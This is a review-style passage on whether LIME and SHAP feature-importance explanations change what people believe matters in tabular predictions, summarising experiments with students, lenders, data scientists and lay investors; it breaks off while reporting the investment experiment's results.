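# Do explanations of a model's feature importance change what people think matters in a tabular prediction?

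## What an importance score says and how a change of mind is measured

Tabular prediction is the use of a statistical model to estimate an outcome from a row of recorded facts. A bank's table might have one row per loan applicant, with columns for age, income and debt, which the model uses to estimate the probability of repayment. Each column is an attribute, usually called a "feature" in the technical literature. Many of these models combine attributes in ways too complicated for a person to follow, so researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models intelligible to their users, have developed methods that explain predictions with numbers. A feature attribution gives each attribute a signed number for its contribution to one prediction. An importance score is unsigned and measures only how strongly an attribute influences one prediction or the model as a whole.

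People who see importance scores may learn something about the model, and they may also change their view of loans or flats. A loan officer who keeps seeing a long bar next to "debt" could start to weigh debt more heavily herself, even when she has no model to consult. Whether she would be right to do so depends on what the scores measure.

### How LIME and SHAP score an attribute

Two methods dominate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model may be far too tangled to summarise everywhere and still behave almost like a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case, so LIME fits a simple linear model there and reads the attributions from it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what the standard software does with a table of numbers. For a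 flat of 85 square metres, the steps are these:

1. LIME cuts every column into bins, four by default, with boundaries at the quantiles of the training data. The flat's floor area might fall in the bin from 70 to 90 square metres.
2. It generates a large number of artificial flats. For each one it picks a bin at random in every column, draws a value inside that bin, and runs the original model on the result to get a price.
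3. It marks, for each artificial flat, which columns landed in the same bin as the real flat (1) and which did not (0). The more zeros a flat has, the less weight it gets.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the prices from the ones and zeros, with errors on the heavily weighted flats counting most.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\Bigl(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{k_i}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

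An optional penalty keeps the explanation short. Here f is the original model, x_i is an artificial flat, z_ij is its mark in column j, k_i is the number of columns in which it falls outside the real flat's bin, and ν is the bandwidth, a setting that controls how fast the weight falls off. The output is a list of entries such as "floor area between 70 and 90: plus so many euros".

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the original model is linear, LIME's scores are proportional to the model's coefficients, which is the minimum one would expect. They also found problems. The explanation stays the same while a flat's values change within their bins, but it can change completely when a value crosses a bin boundary. Some bandwidths make a coefficient in the explanation vanish, and for models built from decision trees the method produces artefacts that can mislead. The scores are also local.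 Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an attribute can matter a great deal near one case and little across the whole table, or the reverse, so the method does not support generalising from one flat's scores to the housing market.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) starts from a different question: how should one divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction among the attributes? Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the answer from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose someone reveals a flat's attributes one at a time. Before the first, the best guess is the average prediction. Each revealed attribute moves the guess, and the last one brings it to the actual prediction. The size of each move can depend on the order, so the rule averages over all orders:

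$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of attributes, S is a subset that leaves out attribute i, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction given only the values of the attributes in S. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when attribute i is added to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the attributes in which exactly those in S come before i. The attributions and the average prediction always add up to the model's output. Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only additive scheme that meets this requirement, gives an absent attribute a score of zero, and never lowers an attribute's score when the model changes to depend on it more.

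A linear price model makes the formula easy to check. Say that the model adds 500 euros for a balcony, that 60% of flats have one, and that the attributes are statistically independent. Knowing the other attributes then reveals nothing about the balcony, so every bracket in the sum has the same value, and the attribution reduces to the coefficient times the distance from the mean:

- With a balcony: 500 × (1 − 0.6) = +200 euros.
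- Without one: 500 × (0 − 0.6) = −300 euros.

The two scores differ by 500 euros, as they should, but neither is 500. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023), which reports a pair of experiments on how explanations alter people's thinking, describes a SHAP value of +500 for a balcony as the amount by which having one raises the predicted price. Most people would read it that way, but in the linear case this is slightly wrong, because the score compares the flat with the average flat, not with the same flat minus its balcony. In a city where 90% of flats have balconies, the same model would give +50 to a flat with a balcony and −450 to one without. Averaging the absolute values of the scores over all flats, a common way to get an importance score for the whole model, gives 240 euros in the first city and 90 in the second. An attribute that nearly every case shares will therefore look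 unimportant, however large its coefficient.

LIME would put the balcony at about +500 when present and −500 when absent, because it uses ones and zeros to compare the flat with flats that differ from it on that column. So the two methods can give different numbers for the same flat and the same model without either being wrong, and few users will know which comparison produced the bar on their screen.

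### Relevant to the model, to the prediction, or to the world

"This attribute matters" can mean at least three things. Model reliance is how much the model's output depends on the attribute, which can be tested by changing the attribute's entry in the table and seeing how the prediction changes. Predictive relevance is how much the attribute helps predict the real outcome, regardless of how a given model uses it. Causal effect is how much the outcome would change if someone changed the attribute in the world, say by adding a balcony to the house. LIME and SHAP work from the model's outputs and score model reliance.

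Garreau and von Luxburg recount a medical case that shows the difference between a model's reliance on an attribute, the attribute's predictive relevance, and its causal effect. Researchers trained a model to predict death from pneumonia, and it assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The model did rely on asthma. Asthma probably had predictive relevance too, since asthmatic patients likely got the quickest treatment and so survived more often in the records. But asthma does not itself protect patients, and a hospital that acted as if it did would have treated them more slowly and put them in danger.

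A model's reliance on a column can also differ from that column's predictive relevance. For example, a table might have two nearly identical columns, living area and heated area, and a model might use only living area. For one large flat, living area lifts the predicted price 1,000 euros above the average. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME ignores columns the model does not use, so heated area gets a score of zero, up to sampling noise. That score reflects only which of the two columns the model happened to use. Heated area predicts the price almost as well as living area, and a model retrained without the living-area column would rely on heated area instead, with hardly any loss of accuracy.

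The SHAP result depends on whether the calculation treats the columns as independent. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction given the values of the columns in S, and anyone who knows the heated area practically knows the living area. Whichever of the two columns comes first therefore accounts for the whole 1,000-euro gap, and averaging over the two orders gives each column 500 euros. But the exact calculation is hard, and the usual shortcuts assume independence. Under that assumption, heated area provides no information about living area, so living area gets 1,000 euros and heated area gets nothing.

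Milder versions of this are common in real tables. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model on the same 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, to tell those with a past heart attack from those without. The models reached comparable accuracy, and SHAP gave the same top three attributes for all four. Below those, the order varied. Body mass index came last of ten in two models and seventh in another, and alcohol consumption and waist-hip ratio also changed places between models. LIME scores for a single person differed in direction, with alcohol consumption counting towards a heart attack in two models and against it in the other two. Salih and colleagues add that an attribute with a clear link to the outcome can score low because the model has already used a correlated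 column, and that neither method can establish causes.

A high score in an accurate model is some reason to think that the attribute helps to predict the outcome, but a low score is a much weaker reason to think that it does not. Someone who still believes that an attribute matters after seeing it score near zero may be stubborn or may be right, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

### Measuring what a person thinks matters

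The most direct way to measure a change of mind is to ask people how much they think each feature matters, before and after they see the explanations. Their answers can be ratings, rankings or estimates, and the researcher compares the prior belief with the posterior one.

The simplest way to measure what people think matters is a rating scale. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, October 2026) gives an example for the attribute "Credit Score" in a loan approval model. Respondents use a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate, among other things, whether the credit score should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important for the outcome, and whether it is fair that it influences the outcome. The items come from a questionnaire that the same group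 tested on 1,440 people and described in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025). In that test, answers to the three items correlated closely enough to form a single factor, separate from whether people understood what the attribute was.

The scale is reliable, but it is somewhat unclear which belief it measures. People may think a postcode predicts mortgage defaults very well but is unfair to use, and a score that averages the three answers cannot show which of them changed. The 2025 paper states that its items concern an attribute's role in a prediction, not its causal effect, and that they record perception, not tested comprehension. Respondents, however, see only the items themselves. "Important for the outcome" is especially ambiguous when the outcome is loan approval, which is a lender's decision. A person could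 learn from an explanation that the lender's model relies on credit scores and raise their rating accordingly, without changing their view of who repays.

Ratings also tend to cluster in a narrow range. When Rossberg and colleagues collected scores on the full questionnaire for two other datasets in August 2026, the averages per attribute ranged only from 3.52 to 4.52 in one and from 2.94 to 4.00 in the other. They suggest that the attributes may really have been easy, or that people wanted to look competent or overrated their own understanding. This clustering is a problem for a before-and-after design, because an attribute that starts at 4.5 out of 5 can rise by only half a point.

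Asking for estimates in the units of the outcome avoids some of these problems. In Bauer and colleagues' second experiment, estate agents used a slider for each attribute of a flat to enter how much it added to or took from an average listing price. The sliders ran from minus 2,500 to plus 2,500 euros per square metre in steps of 50. The researchers could compare these figures directly with SHAP values, which are also measured from an average, and they paid participants for accuracy, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. Even so, people may state a number they never use. They can report that location matters most and then price flats by their balconies, or repeat a figure they have just read because they suppose the researcher wants it.

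Researchers can estimate revealed weights without asking people what matters to them, by recording many of their decisions and measuring statistically how strongly each attribute affects those decisions. In their first experiment, Bauer and colleagues had lay people decide whether to invest with a series of borrowers, each described by ten traits, and regressed the yes-or-no choices on the traits. The coefficient on patience, for instance, is the weight participants gave to patience, whether or not they could have put it into words.

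Decisions are only indirect evidence of what a person thinks matters. An investor may decline because she doubts the borrower or because she dislikes risk, and the choice looks the same. Ten decisions per person in a stage are too few to estimate ten separate weights for that person, so the estimates describe a group. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that their investment experiment could not measure how an explanation changed any specific belief, and that they added the sliders in the second experiment for this reason. The duplicate-column problem also applies here. If two attributes nearly always rise and fall together, it is impossible to determine by regression which of them a person was looking at.

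While the explanation is still on the screen, neither kind of measure can show whether a person has changed her mind. If she gives patience more weight when it has a long bar beside it, she may believe it matters more, or she may be using the bar as she would use a calculator. Taking the explanation away and having her decide again helps separate the two. Bauer and colleagues had investors make ten decisions unaided, then twenty with the model's help, then decide on the original ten borrowers again, unaided and in a new order, without drawing attention to the repetition. Participants got no feedback on results along the way, so they could not learn from their own wins and losses. If a weight is still shifted in the last round, the change has persisted without the display. But the last round directly followed the aided one, so the design cannot show whether the change will last a year or be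 gone by the next morning. It also cannot distinguish a considered belief from the lingering effect of repeatedly seeing a word in colour.

Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is a different kind of measure because it tests what they know about the model. A person can predict the output accurately while thinking the model is badly wrong about the world.

### Why the comparison group needs predictions too

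When people's beliefs change after they see predictions with explanations, the explanations need not be the cause. An opaque prediction, one shown without any explanation, already carries information about the attributes. An estate agent who sees predicted prices 500 euros apart for two flats that differ only in the balcony can infer that the balcony accounts for the difference. Predictions also change how people work. When Bauer and colleagues showed investors opaque predictions, the estimated weight on every borrower trait shrank while the predictions were visible (three of the drops were statistically significant), presumably because people relied more on the prediction and less on the traits. Anyone who compared explained decisions with unaided ones would have attributed that shift to the explanations.

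Beliefs also change without explanations. In the estate agents' experiment, agents who received neither predictions nor explanations still moved their sliders by 166 euros on average between the first round and the last. Those who saw predictions without explanations moved theirs by 165. Some of this movement is agents reconsidering, and some is surely noise from setting a slider twice. A raw before-and-after difference among agents who saw explanations would include this movement as well as any effect of the explanations.

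To measure the effect of explanations, researchers can take the change among people who saw predictions with explanations and subtract the change among people who saw the same predictions without them. A third group with no aid lets researchers estimate the effect of the predictions separately. The estate agents' experiment had all three groups. The investment experiment had only the two that saw predictions, so it can isolate the effect of the explanations but can't separate the effect of predictions alone from the effects of practice and fatigue.

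Even this comparison measures the combined effect of several differences. The investors who saw LIME bars also read instructions on how to interpret them and had more on the screen to look at. A group shown plausible but arbitrary bars would help to separate the effect of the scores' content from the effect of the attention they attract, but neither experiment included one.

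## How novices and data scientists read importance scores

People read importance scores in several different ways. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, studied these ways with forward simulation, in which participants looked at a case and guessed what a model would predict for it. They began with 20 undergraduates who thought aloud. The students' remarks quoted in the paper are about a model that sorts red wines into two quality classes from five measurements: vinegar taint (acetic acid), sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol. Some students saw only the measurements. Others also saw unsigned importance bars, or signed attribution bars that showed which class each measurement favoured. After each guess, the students saw the model's prediction, so they could learn as they went.

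### What people do with the bars

Students who saw the model's predictions without an explanation picked a few attributes that seemed to separate the two classes and ignored the rest for every wine. They had therefore already formed beliefs about importance from the predictions alone, and these beliefs could be based on very little evidence. One student dismissed pH based on a single wine.

Students who saw unsigned bars used them in three ways. Some looked at the attributes with the longest bars for the current wine and tried to remember earlier wines with similar values on those attributes. Others relied on memory to decide which class each attribute's value suggested (high sulphates for one class, low pH for the other), then added up the bars for each class. A few stopped looking at the measurements and searched for patterns in the bars. One student classified a wine as Type 1 if its vinegar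 taint bar was longer than its alcohol bar, and as Type 2 otherwise.

A rule based only on the bars fails because an attribute's score depends on its value. Suppose that average alcohol is 10.5% and that each percentage point above or below it moves the model's output by 0.4. Alcohol then moves the output 0.8 towards high quality for a wine with 12.5% alcohol, and 0.8 towards low quality for a wine with 8.5%. If alcohol decides both predictions, the model puts the wines in opposite classes even though their alcohol bars are equally long. The student could tell the wines apart only by reading the measurements, and had stopped doing so.

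Bin Rawshan and colleagues produced the unsigned display by setting every negative attribution to zero, so even an attribute that counted strongly against the prediction had no bar and looked the same as one the model ignored. Taken literally, this also means that all the visible bars supported the same class, so a student who was sure which class one long bar supported already had the answer. Some students still weighed the bars against each other, which is reasonable for anyone who takes them as a full account of what mattered.

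With signed bars, all the students ended up adding the bars on each side, often only the longest ones, and choosing the class with the larger total. This works even for someone who has never thought about how alcohol affects a wine, because attributions of this kind add up to the model's output, exactly in SHAP and approximately in LIME.

### From twenty students to 335 people

Bin Rawshan and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 335 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. They turned away another 165, a third of everyone who tried, for failing basic questions about the display, such as which two attributes were most important for the case shown. The results therefore describe only people who had shown they could read the chart.

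Each participant worked with wines, with plots of forest (where the model predicted the type of tree cover from elevation, distance to water and so on) or with census records (where it predicted an income class). LIME explained the wine and income models, and SHAP the forest model. After ten practice cases with feedback, participants predicted 18 cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it, and then went through the whole procedure a second time. These are the percentages they got right, where guessing would give about 50:

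| | Income | Forest | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bars on screen | 85.8 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| Unsigned bars on screen | 80.1 | 61.7 | 65.4 |
| Trained with signed bars, now removed | 79.7 | 56.6 | 66.7 |
| Trained with unsigned bars, now removed | 73.7 | 58.6 | 69.1 |
| Never saw an explanation | 68.4 | 58.0 | 61.3 |

In the forest results, people who saw signed bars got nearly everything right. When the bars were removed, they did no better than people who had never seen any. They had learned to add up the bars, but apparently learned very little about how the model uses elevation.

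Bin Rawshan and colleagues write that people who had trained with explanations significantly outperformed the others after the explanations were removed. Their tables support this in only one of six comparisons, the one for unsigned bars on wine (69.1% against 61.3%). The gap for signed bars on income is larger, at 11 points, but not significant. This may be partly because the researchers assigned only about one participant in seven to the group without explanations, or roughly 16 people per dataset, which is too few to detect a moderate difference. Some lasting learning on income is therefore quite possible, but there is no sign of it on forest cover.

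### Inferring a strategy from someone's answers

The online participants did not think aloud, so Bin Rawshan and colleagues had to infer their strategies from their answers. For this they built CoAX, a cognitive model, meaning a program that imitates the steps of a person's reasoning. In most versions of it, a person who meets a new wine recalls earlier ones and lets them vote. A remembered wine x′ votes on the new wine x with weight

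$$S(x,x')=e^{-\alpha d(x,x')+A}=\frac{e^{-\alpha d(x,x')}}{\sqrt{\Delta t}},\qquad A=-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln \Delta t$$

Here d is the distance between the two wines, α is how sharply the person distinguishes close matches from distant ones, and Δt is the time since the person saw the remembered wine. If A falls below a threshold, the person has forgotten that wine. The probability of answering "Type 1" is the share of the total weight that belongs to remembered wines of Type 1.

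Under this formula, a recent case can count more than a closer match. A wine identical to the new one but seen nine steps ago has weight 1/√9, or about 0.33. A less similar wine, with a numerator of 0.5, has weight 0.5 if it was seen one step ago. If the two belong to different classes, the person chooses the more recent wine's class 60% of the time.

The strategies differ in what goes into the distance d. It can cover the same few attributes every time, the attributes with the longest bars in the present case, or the lengths of the bars instead of the measurements. People who add up the bars need a different formula:

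$$P(\text{Type 1})=\sigma\Bigl(\zeta\sum_r a_r\,y_r\Bigr)$$

Here a_r is the length of the bar for attribute r, y_r is +1 if the attribute favours Type 1 and −1 if it favours Type 2, ζ is the person's sensitivity to the total, and σ is a function that turns the total into a probability. Signed bars show y_r directly. With unsigned bars, the person has to recall y_r from similar cases and can get it wrong.

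The researchers fitted each strategy to each block of 18 answers and kept the one that fitted best after a penalty for extra parameters. While unsigned bars were on screen, 37 to 39% of participants, depending on the dataset, seemed to be adding up attributions. Another 18 to 37% matched cases on the longest bars, 3 to 7% read the bars alone, and the remaining 22 to 35% behaved as if there were no explanation. Once signed bars disappeared, only 32 to 65% kept trying to add up attributions from memory, and the rest used a fixed set of attributes instead. These figures exclude the 14% of participants whose answers best fit random guessing.

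With unsigned bars, adding them up gave the best accuracy on every dataset. Wine was the only dataset where reading the bars alone was significantly less accurate than adding them up, and so few people read them alone that the other two comparisons provide little evidence. The case against reading the bars alone rests mainly on the logic of the alcohol example.

The reliability of these percentages depends on how well CoAX fits participants' answers. Bin Rawshan and colleagues compared it with three standard learning algorithms, each trained on the same ten practice cases and tuned to the participant's answers. CoAX assigned the answers people chose an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 63% with no explanation, 68% with unsigned bars and 73% with signed bars. The best of the other algorithms assigned them 56%, 55% and 65%.

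But CoAX has more adjustable parameters, which almost automatically improves a model's fit. The usual correction is the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter; lower scores are better. CoAX is still narrowly ahead with no explanation (26.0 against 26.7) and with unsigned bars (25.8 against 27.0). With signed bars it scores 25.7, clearly worse than a small neural network (21.3) and a nearest-neighbour method (22.3), although the paper's table prints the CoAX figure in bold as the best.

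The researchers also report a correlation of 0.988 between the accuracy of real and simulated participants on the income data. A close match was likely, because they had fitted the simulated participants' settings and mix of strategies to the real participants. Even so, the simulated participants scored 3 to 8 points lower than the real ones in every condition. CoAX is best taken as a plausible account of how people use unsigned bars, with rough estimates of how many people use each strategy.

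### Predicting the model with the wrong rule in mind

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found that people can do well at forward simulation, which is supposed to show that they understand a model, and still be wrong about which parts of the input the model uses. The study used synthetic time series rather than tabular data. Each of the 200 participants saw jagged lines of 200 points, each containing a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) 30 points wide. The rest of the line had bumps of similar size, so the important stretch was hard to spot, and a heatmap marked it. Much like an unsigned importance score, the heatmap showed where to look, but the viewer still had to read the value there.

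Baer and colleagues simulated both the data and the classifier, so they knew the correct explanation and could make it wrong by a chosen amount. They shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one, and showed each level to a separate group of about 50 people. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% correctness, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The two lowest groups did clearly worse than the top one and hardly better than guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, since the data fit anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. These averages describe few individuals well. Worse explanations mostly reduced the number of people who worked out the task at all. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 participants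 got at least 16 of 20 lines right, while many of the others stayed near chance. At the two lowest levels, nobody got more than 15.

Afterwards Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the AI used. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 described something else, such as a trend or the position of the highlighted area, and 2 had no answer. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and some of the nine may have had the right idea but expressed it badly, since the shape of an abstract line is hard to describe. Conversely, at the 85% level, 9 of the 17 people who named the right pattern scored below 16. Stated belief and forward simulation would therefore have led to different conclusions about many people in this study.

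Across the four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap and did not mention the line beneath it, which is the same mistake as reading the bars and ignoring the wine.

The results could differ with a table. A column called "debt" brings associations to mind, which Baer and colleagues deliberately removed. Those associations might help people see past a poor explanation, or make them miss what a good one shows. Real errors in LIME or SHAP would also look different from a highlight shifted sideways. Because every group had a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether a 70% correct one is worse than none.

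### Feeling that one has understood

People are poor judges of how much they have learned from an explanation. In Baer and colleagues' two lowest groups, where accuracy was close to chance, 40% and 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Psychologists call a similar everyday effect the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how something like a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested whether SHAP produces the same illusion.

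Participants played private lenders on a crowd-lending website. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default predicted from seven attributes by a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. A cell was red if its value raised the predicted risk above the average of 32%, and blue if it lowered the risk. Hovering over a cell showed the amount, for example a reduction of 7 percentage points for an applicant with three or more dependents. Participants could load more requests and try out invented ones. Forty people did the study in a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online.

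The outcome was participants' rating of their own understanding from 1 to 7. The researchers told them that a 4 meant understanding which attributes matter more than others, and a 7 meant knowing how much each value contributes and how attributes interact. The rating is therefore a direct claim to know what matters in the model. Participants gave it after exploring the explanations, after writing an account of how the model works, after a test of eight predictions, and after seeing their results. The online group also gave a rating at the start, when they had seen predictions without explanations.

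The online group's average rating rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when the explanations appeared, but had fallen to 3.64 by the end, lower than before they had seen any SHAP values. The moderated group's average fell from 4.60 after the exploration to 3.73 at the end. The final rating was lower than the one given after exploring for 63% of moderated participants and 72% of online participants. On the test, moderated participants got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and online participants got 2.66, while guessing would have given 1.86.

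Part of this decline is unsurprising, since people who learn that they got three out of eight questions right will probably lower their opinion of themselves, whatever they studied beforehand. No group completed the whole procedure without explanations, so the size of the drop can't be attributed to SHAP. The better evidence comes from the moderated group, whose average fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they tried to write down how the model worked, before any test or feedback. The online participants showed no significant drop at that point, but they had spent an average of 3.8 minutes with the explanations, compared with 9.8 in the moderated group, and probably thought less hard about what they wrote.

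This matters for studies that ask people whether an explanation helped. If Chromik and colleagues had stopped after the exploration, they would have reported, based on the ratings, that SHAP improved understanding.

### From single cases to a general ranking

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their remarks suggest where the false confidence came from. They could follow the shading for one loan but had trouble generalizing from it. One said that credit history always went with the prediction, then loaded more requests and found a counterexample. Another concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, thought this made no sense, and missed that a further attribute, such as gender, was also involved. Some assumed that if two dependents had a certain effect, more would have a larger one. When predictions contradicted a rule like this, several participants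 called the model illogical and continued to believe the rule.

Averaging the scores over all cases creates problems of its own, though it looks like the obvious remedy. Suppose that having several dependents lowers the predicted risk by 7 points for half of the applicants who have them and raises it by 7 for the other half, because the effect depends on income. Among these applicants, the average absolute score is 7, which would rank the attribute fairly high, but the average signed score is zero. A lender who sees only the absolute average learns that dependents matter, but she assumes a direction and gets it wrong for half of these applicants. If she sees only the signed average, she wrongly concludes that dependents don't matter for any of them.

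The average still fairly measures how much an attribute moves this model's predictions across the table. People misuse it when they read it as a fact about one applicant or as the direction of the attribute's effect. The students who saw unsigned bars for a single wine also filled in the direction from memory, but they had that wine's values to check against, which an average over the table does not provide.

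### Does training in machine learning help?

One might expect data scientists to do better, because they use these plots at work. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed 12 experts and 11 novices, all data scientists or students of the field aged 21 to 30, in sessions of a little over an hour. Participants explored a model that predicts who survived the Titanic from attributes such as sex, age, fare and passenger class. Their notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, included a bar chart of average importance, plots of how the scores vary with an attribute's value, and explanations of the predictions for single passengers. They could also write their own code, and a separate tutorial used income data to show them how to read SHAP plots. At the end they answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the plots.

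Novices got 80.9% of the questions right on average, and experts got 74.2%. The difference is less than one question and about the size of its standard error, and the researchers report no significance test. This is too little evidence to say that novices read SHAP better, and it doesn't support the idea that experts do. Both groups were very confident in their answers, with novices averaging 5.95 out of 7 and experts 6.1.

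There is also some doubt about how participants were classified as novices or experts. Naqvi and colleagues used a 31-question test of AI literacy, with 67% as the threshold for an expert, and say that they overrode it in rare cases when an interview suggested a different classification. But 7 of the 11 listed novices scored above the threshold, including one whose 93.55% tied for the highest score in the study, and one expert scored 45%. The interviews may well have been more reliable than the test, since in an earlier round of recruitment people with high scores had turned out to know little and to be using generative AI during the sessions. Even so, because a third of the sample was classified contrary to their test scores, the groups differ more in experience and manner than in measured knowledge.

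The sessions do show in detail how people reason from SHAP plots. Novices studied the plots carefully, went back to them before answering, and tended to treat them as the truth. One called them more accurate than his or her own intuition. Novices also inferred from the scores what had happened on the ship. One explained the score for high fares by suggesting that passengers in the best class were in a safer part of the ship and had more lifeboats. Another thought that older passengers had failed to reach the boats. Either explanation could be true, but both novices had gone from what the model relied on to what caused passengers to live or die, apparently without noticing the shift.

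Careful study did not prevent misreadings. One novice remembered a plot as showing that men were more likely than women to survive the Titanic, and then judged that a single prediction agreed with the plot. Women in fact survived far more often, as another novice correctly read from the plots.

Experts came with hypotheses about the data and used SHAP, if at all, to check them. Many preferred to write their own code, and several wanted to know how the software calculated its numbers. One asked whether a value of minus 0.86 was a slope. It isn't, as the balcony example showed, but a reader who doesn't ask may well assume it is. Novices preferred the bar charts of single and average scores to the denser plots and a table of counterfactual explanations, while experts found the bar charts too simple and possibly biased and preferred the other two.

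The experts' caution had a drawback, because many formed a view early on and then stopped consulting the plots. Several noticed odd results that came from the data or the model but blamed SHAP for them, which gave them a further reason to ignore it. Only two recognised that the plots had exposed a problem in the data or the model. So an expert who keeps her beliefs after seeing the scores may have examined the evidence and found it weak, or may have hardly looked at it. A novice who changes her beliefs may have done so only because the chart looked authoritative.

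This study is about expertise in machine learning, which is different from knowledge of the subject that the model predicts. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that experts also checked SHAP against their domain knowledge, but they chose the Titanic dataset because it calls for no specialist knowledge, and they did not measure what participants knew about it. Estate agents and employment counsellors often know the subject but not machine learning. They may never have heard of a Shapley value and still have firm views, formed over years of work, about what a balcony is worth or who will find a job.

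## Lay investors shown LIME explanations of borrower traits

Bauer and colleagues recruited 607 lay people on Prolific for an investment experiment. They tested whether LIME bars changed the weight participants gave to each borrower trait, both while the bars were visible and afterwards. They chose traits such as having older siblings so that participants would start without strong beliefs about how each trait relates to returning a favour.

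### The investment game

Each participant played an investor who starts a round with 10 monetary units, looks at a borrower's traits, and either keeps the money or hands over all of it. If she keeps it, she and the borrower each earn 10. If she invests, the borrower holds 30 units. He can keep them all, which leaves her with nothing, or pay back 10, which the researchers double, so that both end up with 20. To maximise her average earnings, an investor should invest whenever she thinks repayment is more likely than not, since a 50% chance of 20 units is worth 10 units on average.

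The borrowers were 50 real people who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay. Their ten traits were the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), competitiveness, patience, gender, whether they had younger siblings, and whether they had older siblings. Investors saw the personality traits, competitiveness and patience on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

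Bauer and colleagues trained a model on 1,054 other people from the earlier study. Its predictions were correct for 69.3% of the borrowers that participants met. During the 20 aided decisions, every participant saw a sentence predicting whether the borrower would repay. The 306 people in the opaque group saw nothing else from the model. The 301 in the explained group also saw a coloured bar for each trait, green if it counted towards repayment and red if against. The bars had no numbers, but longer ones meant stronger influence. Both groups read in the instructions that the model used only the ten traits they could see themselves.

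On average, competitiveness and patience had the longest bars. High competitiveness counted against repayment, and high patience counted in favour of it. Agreeableness had almost no influence on the predictions.

### Recovering the weights from decisions

To estimate how the weights changed, Bauer and colleagues compared the unaided decisions at the start with those in a later stage, using this regression:

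$$Y_{ijs}=\beta_1 X_j+\beta_2 (X_j\times I_s)+\beta_3 (X_j\times E_i)+\beta_4 (X_j\times E_i\times I_s)+\gamma_{is}+\varepsilon_{ijs}$$

Y is 1 if participant i invested with borrower j in stage s, and 0 otherwise. X_j is the borrower's traits, I_s is 1 in the later stage and 0 at the start, and E_i is 1 for participants who saw explanations. γ accounts for each participant's general willingness to invest, and ε is the error term.

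For a given trait, β1 is the opaque group's starting weight and β2 is how much that weight changed. β3 allows the explained group to start from a different weight. β4 is the additional change in the explained group. It is the estimate of interest, and statisticians call it a difference-in-differences. (Bauer and colleagues' text calls the opaque group's change β3, but in their equation as printed it is β2.)

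In the online appendix, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz report the weights for each group and stage:

| | Opaque: before | With aid | After | Explained: before | With aid | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | −0.039 | −0.020 | −0.044 | −0.035 | −0.096 | −0.087 |
| Patience | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| Agreeableness | 0.081 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.078 |

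A weight of −0.035 on competitiveness means that a borrower one standard deviation more competitive than an otherwise identical one was roughly 3.5 percentage points less likely to get the investment. From before to after the aided stage, this weight changed by −0.052 in the explained group and −0.005 in the opaque group, so the explanations account for about −0.047. The regression estimate is −0.048, and the difference is due to rounding.

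Bauer and colleagues do not interpret the results for gender, conscientiousness, neuroticism and younger siblings, because only one of the two groups gave these traits significant weight at the start. That is a careful choice, but it means their conclusions are based on six of the ten traits.

### What changed while the bars were visible

With the bars on screen, the explanations increased the weight on competitiveness by 240.0% and on patience by 94.6%, and reduced the weight on agreeableness by 44.7%. Each percentage is β4 divided by the explained group's starting weight, so 240.0% is 0.084 divided by 0.035. That percentage is very high because a moderate shift is being divided by a small starting weight, but the effect is still large. The weight on competitiveness reached −0.096, slightly larger in magnitude than the starting weight on agreeableness, which was then by far the most influential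 trait.

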